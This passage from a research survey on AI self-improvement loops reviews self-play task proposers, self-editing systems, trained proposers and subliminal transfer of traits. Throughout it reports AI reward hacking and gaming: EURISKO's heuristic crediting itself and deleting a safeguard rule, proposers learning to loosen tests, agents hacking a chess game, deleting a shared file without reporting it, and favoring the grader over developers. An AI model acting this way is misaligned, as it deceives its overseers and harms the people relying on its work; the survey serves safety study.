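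### Running out of useful tasks

Even with the strict check, the model in *Survive or Collapse* stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly for about the first 160 steps and then more slowly, mostly by reusing old tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training data. Letting in some invalid tasks did not help. Pu, Weng and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

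A solver can also become too predictable to give its proposer useful feedback. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) compared two ways of training the solver. One soon made the solver's answers almost deterministic, so it solved most tasks either every time or never. A reward like Absolute Zero's gives nearly all such tasks zero, so the proposer can't tell which ones were closer to being useful. With that training method, self-play eventually solved about as many problems as ordinary training without self-play.

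The tasks also become alike. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* found that question writers stagnated early in training, at about the point where solvers had stopped improving in previous work. Standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this, because a question about trains and one about boats can use different words but need the same calculation.

The problem is probably worse where no program can check answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (November 2026) describes proposers in such areas drifting toward tidy, familiar tasks and neglecting rarer, more demanding ones. Without reliable success rates, they may also swing between trivial tasks and ones that are far too hard.

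### SEAL: writing the training data and the settings

The proposals in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) are much closer to direct changes in the weights. The paper's system, SEAL, writes a "self-edit" that contains text to train on and can also include training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes out its implications as a self-edit. The system trains a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, then asks the copy questions without showing it the passage. The system then trains the original model on the most helpful self-edit for each passage, so that it learns to write better ones. This test measures how training on a proposal affects the model's answers, which the filter in Absolute Zero does not measure.

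| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before SEAL's training | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's implications, after SEAL's training | 47.0% |

A 7-billion-parameter model learned to write training text for itself that was about as useful as text from a much stronger model. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose settings and ways of transforming examples for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers already knew the model could solve all of them with the right settings.

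When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, performance on the earlier passages gradually declined. Testing is also slow, since each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to train and evaluate, and it requires someone to supply questions with known answers.

In the first experiment, people wrote the instruction to list implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) let a newer model write that instruction and choose the settings. In one version, the model saw the two best and two worst instructions from an archive that started with instructions written by people.

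With the archive, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 45.1% by the third set of measurements and then fell to 36.5%. The first score was low because the model had chosen a learning rate that damaged it. The instructions it wrote in each round became almost identical. Their average similarity in wording rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and in the last two rounds their settings were exactly the same. No new instruction displaced the two best ones, so the model kept reading and imitating the same examples. Without the archive, similarity rose only to about 0.92, but accuracy never passed 29%.

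Accuracy also fell over the rounds with the best human-written instruction, which asked for several rewrites of the passage, from 50.3% to 40.7%. Repeatedly training a model on text it wrote can therefore reduce its accuracy even when the instruction never changes. Cheong and colleagues left the original passages out of the training text, which may have made the decline worse.

### An alarming trace

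When Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, the model produced some reasoning that worried them. In one example, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and urged more research on safety in such systems.

One trace is very weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues mention several such cases but give no rate, and they do not report how often the same model wrote similar things before training or after training on human-written tasks. The proposer's job is to write puzzles that are hard to solve, so talk of outsmarting others may be a grandiose description of that job. A useful test would be to give all three versions of the model the same prompts, count the worrying traces, and check whether they are associated with any difference in behavior.

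The trace does illustrate a gap in the filter. Absolute Zero's rewards depend on the format of a reply, whether a task is valid and whether an answer is correct, so they don't penalize hostile reasoning in a well-formatted reply.

### Correct answers to which questions?

The tasks a proposer selects determine what the model becomes good at. Suppose two proposers each supply 10,000 programming tasks, and an automated filter confirms that every answer is correct. In the first set, 1% of the tasks involve getting around access controls, and in the second, 40% do. The filter accepts both sets, but a model trained on the second gets forty times as much practice at getting around access controls. The filter's false acceptance rate is zero for wrong answers but effectively 100% for unsafe choices of tasks, because it checks only the answers.

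The difficulty reward could favor such tasks. If a solver succeeds at 90% of ordinary tasks and 25% of tasks about breaking into systems, Absolute Zero's formula gives a reward of 0.1 for the first kind and 0.75 for the second. The reward could therefore steer practice toward a skill that developers deliberately left out of training. None of these experiments tested for this. Absolute Zero bans certain packages, but the ban only limits what a program can do to the computer that runs it and doesn't restrict what the model learns from the program.

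For example, Self-play SWE-RL trains a model to write bugs and hide them from tests. Every accepted bug is a valid exercise, and the resulting model is better at repairing software. But Wei, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to create bugs and weaken tests could be misused, and they measured only repair. Before using this model to propose changes in a self-improvement loop, an engineer would need to know whether it also hides faults when nobody has asked it to.

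Some designs do judge the choice of tasks. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* adds a third role, the Guide, which scores proposed problems for relevance, after its task writer had learned to exploit its reward. A similar judge could look for dangerous topics, but it would be a language model that makes errors too, possibly the same ones as the proposer. The trained model also needs its own safety tests, because reading the tasks would not reveal every risk. In their survey of trustworthy self-improvement, Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety, and generated data can carry traits that no reader would notice.

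## Proposers that are themselves trained or rewritten

Training the proposer added little in Absolute Zero and more in R-Zero, but in both systems the proposer only wrote practice problems. Developers can also train a proposer to write better changes to an agent, or let it rewrite itself. Any improvement or flaw in the proposer then carries over into its later proposals.

### EURISKO's heuristics about heuristics

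Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976, when his earlier program, AM, was producing few good concepts. AM invented mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code, guided by rules of thumb called heuristics. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of AM's new concepts that were good eventually fell from 62.5% to below 10%. Lenat had written AM's heuristics for set theory, but by then it was working on arithmetic and number theory. EURISKO therefore stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that it could use heuristics to change heuristics.

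At first, this produced terrible results. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, blames the way the program stored heuristics. Each heuristic had one condition and one action, and each of these was a block of code that could be more than a page long. Changing a block that size nearly always ruined it. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among many labeled slots with narrow purposes. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same operators began to produce a high share of valid heuristics.

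One of EURISKO's rules was to generalize any heuristic that had often succeeded. Following this rule, EURISKO generalized a heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when H12 might apply. The new version passed that test much more often but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which banned replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, remained permanently.

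Learned heuristics could greatly improve proposals. In a simulation of biological evolution, Lenat found almost no progress with random mutations and rapid progress when heuristics guided them. The heuristics linked traits that worked well together, so an animal might get thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat in the same generation.

They could also steer proposals toward flaws in the scoring. EURISKO designed fleets for Traveller, a war game with more than 100 pages of rules, and won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Its first mutations were random. It then drew design rules from the winning fleets and used them to limit later mutations. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. In the game, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit left 100 people, enough to run the ship.

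EURISKO rated each heuristic's usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and, other things being equal, gave priority to those with higher ratings. H59, one of the first heuristics it wrote, quickly reached 999, though Johnson reports that it did nothing useful. Lenat eventually found that H59 got its rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

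This was reward hacking inside the proposer, since the ratings influenced which heuristics would shape later proposals. It was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could alter any safeguard written in its code. Lenat finally protected a small part of the code from the rest of the system. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics, but EURISKO happened to delete that rule among the first.

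### Promptbreeder: changing the instruction to mutate

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their system evolves task-prompts, which tell a model how to approach a kind of question, together with mutation-prompts, which tell it how to rewrite a task-prompt:

new task-prompt = LLM(mutation-prompt + task-prompt)

new mutation-prompt = LLM(hyper-mutation-prompt + mutation-prompt)

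The hyper-mutation-prompt never changes. It reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction".

The population has 50 units, each usually with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The system compares two units on 100 training questions and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It picks one of nine mutation operators at random. Two of these rewrite the mutation-prompt and apply the new one immediately, so the next comparison reflects its effect. But a mutation-prompt's survival depends on the task-prompts in its unit, so a poor one can last for a while alongside a strong task-prompt that it did not produce.

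Some operators have the model extend a list of existing prompts. When the list ran from worst to best, the model tended to imitate the last entry. Fernando and colleagues got more varied proposals by falsely telling the model that the list ran from best to worst.

With the PaLM 2-L model, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.2% for OPRO, which uses a single fixed mutation-prompt, though the two systems also differ in other ways. When the researchers removed Promptbreeder's self-referential parts one at a time, results got worse in nearly all cases, but the most valuable part was the initial rewording of the task, which happens before any mutation-prompt has evolved.

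### Hyperagents: an editable proposer against a fixed one

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could edit its own code but not the procedure for deciding what to improve. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction by combining a task agent, which carries out tasks, and a meta agent, which writes the changes, in one program that the meta agent can edit. In the main experiments, the language model, the rule for choosing parents and the evaluation stay fixed.

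One experiment had two tasks. The task agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers ran each version five times for 100 rounds. These are the median scores on test tasks:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed at its starting version | 0.0 | 0.213 |
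| Editable meta agent without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable meta agent did significantly better than the fixed one on both tasks. However, the zero for paper decisions is misleading. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and guesses in the right format would presumably have scored well above zero. Much of the gap may therefore come from whether the meta agent fixed the format. The editable version scored higher than the hand-adapted system, but not by a statistically significant margin, and it did no better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on the Polyglot programming exercises.

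A second experiment tested the proposer separately from the agent it had built, and found that skill at proposing changes accounted for almost all of the improvement on a new subject. The researchers took programs evolved on the first two tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The score rose by 0.630 with both the evolved meta agent and the evolved task agent, by 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent, by 0.100 with only the evolved task agent, and by zero with neither.

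That skill may only help early on. When the meta agent could keep editing itself for 200 rounds, the original program reached 0.610 and the evolved ones 0.640, which was not a significant difference.

The evolved meta agents wrote code to track scores across versions and keep notes. One note recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step was to combine them. Such notes can improve later proposals because they change what the language model reads, even though the model itself never changes.

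Yu and colleagues, whose agents design learned optimizers, describe a similar development. After some disappointing versions, their hyper agent banned the task agent from making minor or irrelevant edits. Later, it told itself to inspect earlier patches for truly new designs, and then gave the task agent two new directions. The score rose from 0.918 to 0.971. This episode does not show that the hyper agent's changes to its own instructions helped, because a hyper agent with fixed instructions might have suggested the same directions.

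Pu and colleagues find that studies of reusable improvement procedures have concentrated on gains in ability, with less attention to whether safety constraints survive.

### Evo²: training the proposer's weights

*Evo²* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains the model that writes the changes. That model, Qwen3.8-27B, edits an agent's harness as the Proposer, and studies the results and advises on what to do next as the Reflector. A separate copy of the original model, the executor, does the tasks inside the harness. The executor never changes, so any change in the score comes from the harness or from noise.

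In each round, the system picks a parent from a tree of earlier harnesses. The Proposer reads the parent's code and results and edits the code, and the system tests the new version. The Reflector then reads the code, the edit, the change in score, and logs of relevant successes and failures. It can send the harness back to the Proposer for revision, have the Proposer borrow a strategy from another branch of the tree, or keep the harness as it is. The system tests the harness again after any change.

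Let V(h) be the average task score of harness h. The main part of each role's reward is

Proposer's reward = V(harness after its edit) − V(harness before its edit)

Reflector's reward = V(harness after the change it requested) − V(harness before that change)

Suppose the parent solves 40% of the tasks, the Proposer's edit raises this to 46%, and the revision the Reflector requests lowers it to 44%. The Proposer receives a reward of 0.06 for the first edit. The Reflector receives −0.02, and so does the Proposer for carrying out the revision. If the Reflector had kept the edited harness, it would have received zero, so it can learn when not to request a revision.

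Edits that do not run or have no effect receive a penalty. The Reflector gets credit for a gain only if the logs show that the added code actually ran, so it is rewarded less often for lucky scores.

Training starts with a collection of past attempts. Some contain a good idea in an unusable form, so the system looks for edits that the model described in its reasoning but never submitted. If a later edit in a series is faulty, the system returns to the last valid edit and lets the model continue from there. The model first learns to imitate successful edits and advice from this collection.

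The model is then trained with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it writes several replies, and the system subtracts the average reward from each reply's reward. Suppose four replies propose edits to the same harness, and the edits change its score by 12, 2, 0 and −2 points. The average is 3, so the adjusted rewards are 9, −1, −3 and −5. Training makes the first edit more likely and the others less likely, including the one that raised the score by 2 points.

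The two roles depend on each other, so while one is being trained, a frozen copy of the model plays the other. The Reflector's reward, for example, is based on what the frozen Proposer builds from its advice. The system replaces the frozen copy after each round of training. It also picks very strong and very weak parent harnesses more often than middling ones, so the model practices both refining good harnesses and repairing bad ones.

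Evo² reached 82.1% on Polyglot, compared with 62.6% for the strongest of four earlier systems. On SWE-bench Verified it reached 48.3% against 41.0%, and on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, 58.0% against 56.0%. The earlier systems all used the untrained model to write their changes, so these figures combine the effects of training and a different search. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the trained and untrained models with the search procedure, executor and parent harnesses held fixed:

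| Benchmark | Score with untrained proposer | Score with trained proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| LoCoMo (memory of long conversations) | 47.2 | 56.5 |
| LongMemEval (memory, not used in the search) | 57.1 | 67.7 |

On Polyglot, the untrained version, which relied on search alone, scored slightly below the strongest earlier system. Training added about 16 points, and borrowing strategies between branches added another 4. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is less certain (p = 0.086).

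This is clearer evidence than AIDE² provides that a better proposer produces better agents. AIDE² compared outer agents and found no difference. Training may still not be the most efficient way to improve the proposer, because collecting the training data required many extra harness tests.

The search can also help without training. With GPT-5-mini in every role and its weights fixed, Evo² solved 48.3% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, while the earlier systems solved at most 24.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the lead was under 3 percentage points. Both comparisons gave Evo² some advantage, because its score could come from the better of its two top harnesses, while each of the other systems had only one.

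Neither role's reward includes a separate measure of safety. The Reflector learns from the same score as the Proposer, even though it looks like a reviewer. If an edit raised the score by exploiting a fault in the tests, both roles would earn a reward, the Proposer for writing the edit and the Reflector for requesting it. The rule that added code must run would not block such an edit, because its code would run.

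### TTT-Discover: training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains a model on the one problem it is trying to solve. It uses reinforcement learning to update the open model gpt-oss-120b during the search, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps its model's weights fixed. Each problem costs a few hundred dollars. TTT-Discover improved the best known bound on a Paul Erdős problem about overlapping sets of numbers, and wrote kernels up to twice as fast as the previous best.

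Only the best solution matters here, so the method does not maximize the average reward. It maximizes

log(average of e^(βR))

where R is an attempt's reward and a larger β gives more weight to high scores. This addresses the problem that Si and colleagues had when they trained a proposer of research ideas and the average rose without better top results. In the earlier example of a simple idea that usually ran and an ambitious one that could score higher, ordinary training favored the simple idea. With β = 20, the simple idea contributes 0.95 × e^(20 × 0.50), or about 21,000, and the ambitious one 0.30 × e^(20 × 0.65), or about 133,000, so training favors the ambitious idea.

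The same weighting magnifies errors in the score. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a bug and gets a perfect 1.0. It adds only 0.001 to the average reward but contributes 0.001 × e²⁰, or about 485,000, to the new average, more than three times as much as the ambitious idea. Discarding the trained model after solving the problem at least keeps it from exploiting the same bug in later problems.

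### When the filter's mistakes become training data

Any unsafe changes from a fixed proposer reach the filter at a steady rate. If the system trains the proposer on the changes that pass, its proposals shift toward whatever the filter accepts, including unsafe changes accepted by mistake.

Consider the coding agent again. In the first round, 90% of its proposals are safe, 9% delete a failing test and 1% loosen a test. The filter accepts 20% of the safe proposals and 0.1% of those that delete tests. Loosening a test raises the score without looking suspicious, so the filter accepts 60% of those. After each round, the system retrains the proposer until the mix of its proposals matches the mix of changes just accepted. The single-round formula then gives both the unsafe share of accepted changes and the unsafe share of the next round's proposals:

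| Round | Proposals that delete tests | Proposals that loosen tests | All unsafe proposals | False acceptance rate | Unsafe share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 6% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 59% | 9.1% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 60% | 23% |
| 4 | almost 0 | 23% | 23% | 60% | 47% |
| 5 | almost 0 | 47% | 47% | 60% | 73% |
| 6 | almost 0 | 73% | 73% | 60% | 89% |

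Without retraining, 3.3% of the accepted changes would have been unsafe in every round.

In the second round, unsafe proposals have fallen from 10% to 3.3%, because the filter catches nearly all the deleted tests and the proposer has stopped suggesting them. But the false acceptance rate has risen from 6% to 59%, although the filter has not changed. An engineer who tracked only the share of unsafe proposals might conclude that training was making the agent safer.

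Each round of training multiplies the odds of a given kind of change, relative to safe changes, by the ratio of their acceptance rates. This factor is 3 for loosened tests (60% / 20%) and 1/200 for deleted tests. Training therefore removes the unsafe habits that the filter catches and strengthens those it accepts more often than safe work.

Starting from a rarer habit gives less protection than it might seem. At a factor of 3 per round, a change that starts as one in a million proposals outnumbers safe changes after 13 rounds. But if the agent makes 1,000 proposals per round, such a change has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the first round, and training cannot strengthen it until it appears.

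Real training usually moves a model much less in each round. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two simple kinds of research idea came to dominate, and their odds rose about twentyfold over 67 rounds, or roughly 4.6% per round. At that pace, the loosened tests would take about 100 rounds to become as common as safe changes. The ideas in the experiment were harmless, but it shows that a favored kind of proposal can become dominant under ordinary reinforcement learning.

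### New behavior or old behavior more often

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also create behavior that the original model never had. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. Trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the original models did better when both had many. They concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely, and had made some others less likely.

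For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. Training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% of the problems on average, and the original solves 1%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 50% on average, and the original solves about 92%.

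Later work challenged this conclusion. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that an original model given many attempts often reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and that trained models keep their lead when only sound reasoning counts. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. The original may still have had a small chance of solving them, since 256 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

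*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) gives stronger evidence of new abilities. The researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of text, then trained it with reinforcement learning to combine them. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than it had practiced. Ordinary training on the same data did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than reweight whole solutions, at least when the model already has the component skills.

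The worked example requires only reweighting, because the agent could already loosen a test. If a proposer also learns to combine skills, it could discover an exploit by joining edits that it previously made only separately. A model could also influence its own training by avoiding certain actions, because training cannot reward behavior that never occurs.

### Traits that spread during training

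A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help a proposer pass almost any filter, while a habit of loosening tests helps only where there are tests to loosen. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for the broader habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

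The versions came from the same run, which points to reinforcement learning itself as the cause. The models were not proposing changes to themselves, and safety training might have altered the trend. But a proposer with this trait would be a problem in a self-improvement loop, where the filter is the grader and imperfectly measures what the engineer wants.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) explains mathematically why some traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in at most 100 attempts, while a general habit of seeking reward can earn them in all 10,000. If all the attempts were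 in that one environment, the trick would have as many chances as the habit.

This complicates building a general-purpose proposer, because varied training is also the natural way to make its skills carry over to new agents. Researchers could test the prediction with a system like Evo² by training one proposer on a single benchmark and another on many, using the same amount of computation for each. They could then give both proposers an unfamiliar agent and a flawed test, and count how often each proposes an edit that exploits the flaw.

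## How a proposer's habits and inputs pass into accepted changes

Something unsafe can enter an accepted change in two ways. The proposer may have an unsafe habit that affects whatever it writes, including work unrelated to the habit. Or it may start out harmless and copy something unsafe from what it reads, such as stored memories, earlier candidates or test results.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

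In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with the trait writes training data on an unrelated subject. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and train a student model on the rest. The student then shows the trait too. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

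*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports an independent reproduction. The researchers instructed teachers to love a particular animal, actor or politician and asked them to continue lists of numbers. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations. A filter removed any that contained something other than correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers trained a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the rest. They trained a control student the same way on numbers that the model wrote without such an instruction. Any difference between the two students should therefore come from the teacher's preference and not from training on numbers in general.

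With Qwen2.5-7B, a student model whose teacher had a strong preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Preferences for politicians had a larger effect than preferences for animals. Students whose teachers favored dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

Reading the numbers would not have revealed the preference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from control sequences. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

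### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start with the same weights as their teacher. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) holds the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction

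J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

The component of this movement along d is proportional to |J(x)d|², which cannot be negative. So whatever the input is about, the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer. Since d gave the teacher its trait, moving in that direction tends to give the student the trait too. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the teacher's change must be detectable in the outputs.

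A model with two weights, u and v, can show the effect. Its number output is u + v, and its preference for owls is u. The teacher and the student are both copies of this model, with both weights starting at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its u to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is then trained to output the same number, which raises each of its weights to 0.5 because both affect the number equally. The student's preference for owls has therefore risen to 0.5, although nobody trained it on owls.

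If the student's liking for owls is instead u − v, the same training leaves it at zero. Training on the numbers passes on the preference only if the student connects numbers and owls in the same way as the teacher, which a copy of the same model usually will.

The theorem covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps keep moving toward the teacher, so whether a trait passes on in full training has to be tested by experiment.

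### From favorite animals to cheating and deletion

A habit of cheating could do more harm in a self-improving system than a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess test in which a model can beat its opponent only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. They added a fixed set of values to a model's internal activity to create a teacher that hacked in nearly every game. They then trained three copies of the original model on 100,000 number sequences written by the teacher.

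The hacking teacher's three students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. To check whether training on numbers damages a model's good behavior by itself, the researchers trained other students on numbers from the original model and from randomly altered teachers. Those students hacked in at most 7.3% of games. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the hacking teacher had rates of 50% or more.

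These students learned from more than plain text, because they were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Text alone can also carry a trait, but less efficiently. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others. A student trained only on the text of the sequences reached 17.0% at best, and needed 50 times as many sequences to do so.

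Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested tool-using agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks that required deleting something, then had it carry out safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every record of these safe tasks that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They trained a student on the remaining records, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the rules, where it could either delete something or take a reversible action.

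The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, and the original model in 1.2%. When the tools actually ran and the agent could look around before acting, 33.9% of the student's attempts destroyed something permanently, compared with 6.4% of the original model's. The results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test.

Training on any agent's records might make a student hastier, so Dang and colleagues added two controls. In one, the student's teacher had learned random harmless tasks. In the other, the teacher had learned the deleting teacher's 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The second control showed that training did have a general effect. That effect vanished once agents could investigate first, but the effect specific to the deleting teacher remained.

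A student model can learn harmful behavior from text it generated itself. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then used them to train students on harmless prompts. In one version, the students generated all the answers and the teacher only supplied the probability it gave to each token. The students still learned the harmful behavior, and more strongly than through ordinary training on the teacher's answers. An aligned teacher also restored a misaligned student's behavior this way. Askin and colleagues conclude that the safety of such training depends on the teacher as well as the data.

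### When the trait does not pass on

The most reliable way to block the effect is to use unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues took a Qwen model that was good at counting letters and trained a Nemotron model on its answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

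The protection is not complete. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of small experiments with models of 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

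Whether a preference passes on also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a preference for wolves passed on best at a medium rank. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. Its students did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the rank-32 student had seen during training, its rate fell to 12.9%. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA removed the effect.

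*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect in three models when it trained all the weights, or when it used plain gradient descent, which lacks the adaptive step sizes of most modern training. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced the effect under both conditions, as did Tang and colleagues. So LoRA makes the effect easier to get but is not necessary. Some models also seem resistant for reasons nobody has identified. Ministral 8B, for example, showed almost no effect in the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues.

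The shared starting point is the condition that matters most for self-improvement, because a system that trains on its own output meets it automatically. Suppose a laboratory finds that the latest version of its coding agent cheats on tests. The laboratory discards that version, then trains a replacement from the clean base model on the correct solutions the discarded version wrote. The replacement starts with the same weights as the cheating version did, so it could learn to cheat from solutions that contain no cheating.

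These experiments show that this is possible but don't establish how likely it is. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and do not claim to know how much the effect matters in commercial training. The researchers mostly used small models and deliberately created strong, artificial traits. Systems that edit only a harness don't train on such data, so their proposers' habits have to pass through instructions and code, which a reviewer can read.

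### How often different models cheat

The habits of available models differ widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, with the last from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

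| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

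An engineer could use any of these models as a proposer. If their rates of unsafe proposals matched their cheating rates, a filter that divides the odds of an unsafe change by 20 would leave 0.04% of accepted changes unsafe with GPT-6.2 Astra and 7.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

But Gray Swan tested agents on ordinary tasks, and no scenario counted how many of an agent's proposed changes to itself were unsafe. An agent that takes shortcuts when cleaning up files might still propose careful edits to its own code, or the reverse. The average also depends on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, and a self-improving agent would meet a different mix of temptations. It would also read the history of which changes had passed, and could learn from it what the filter misses. The rates at which STOP's proposers dropped a sandbox are closer to what an engineer needs, but they cover old models and a single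 kind of change. Gray Swan's results are still a good reason to measure a proposer before using it.

### Unsafe lessons from memory, tools and workflows

A proposer with good habits can still learn bad lessons from its own history. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for harm that arises as an agent improves itself, and examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. It found that even agents running on the leading models of the time showed weakened safety training, hacked rewards during use, and created and reused insecure tools. Adding instructions to the prompt helped somewhat but fell far short of solving these problems.

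An agent's memory can become unsafe even without an attacker. Gong and colleagues note that an agent may summarize a successful strategy but leave out the conditions that made it safe. For example, the owner of one project might let a coding agent skip a permission check to make an urgent repair. The agent might then store the lesson "skipping the permission check fixes this error" and apply it in a project whose owner never allowed this. Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark, EAL-Bench, that links such false memories of permission to unauthorized actions. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that accumulated experience can weaken safety even when none of it is malicious.

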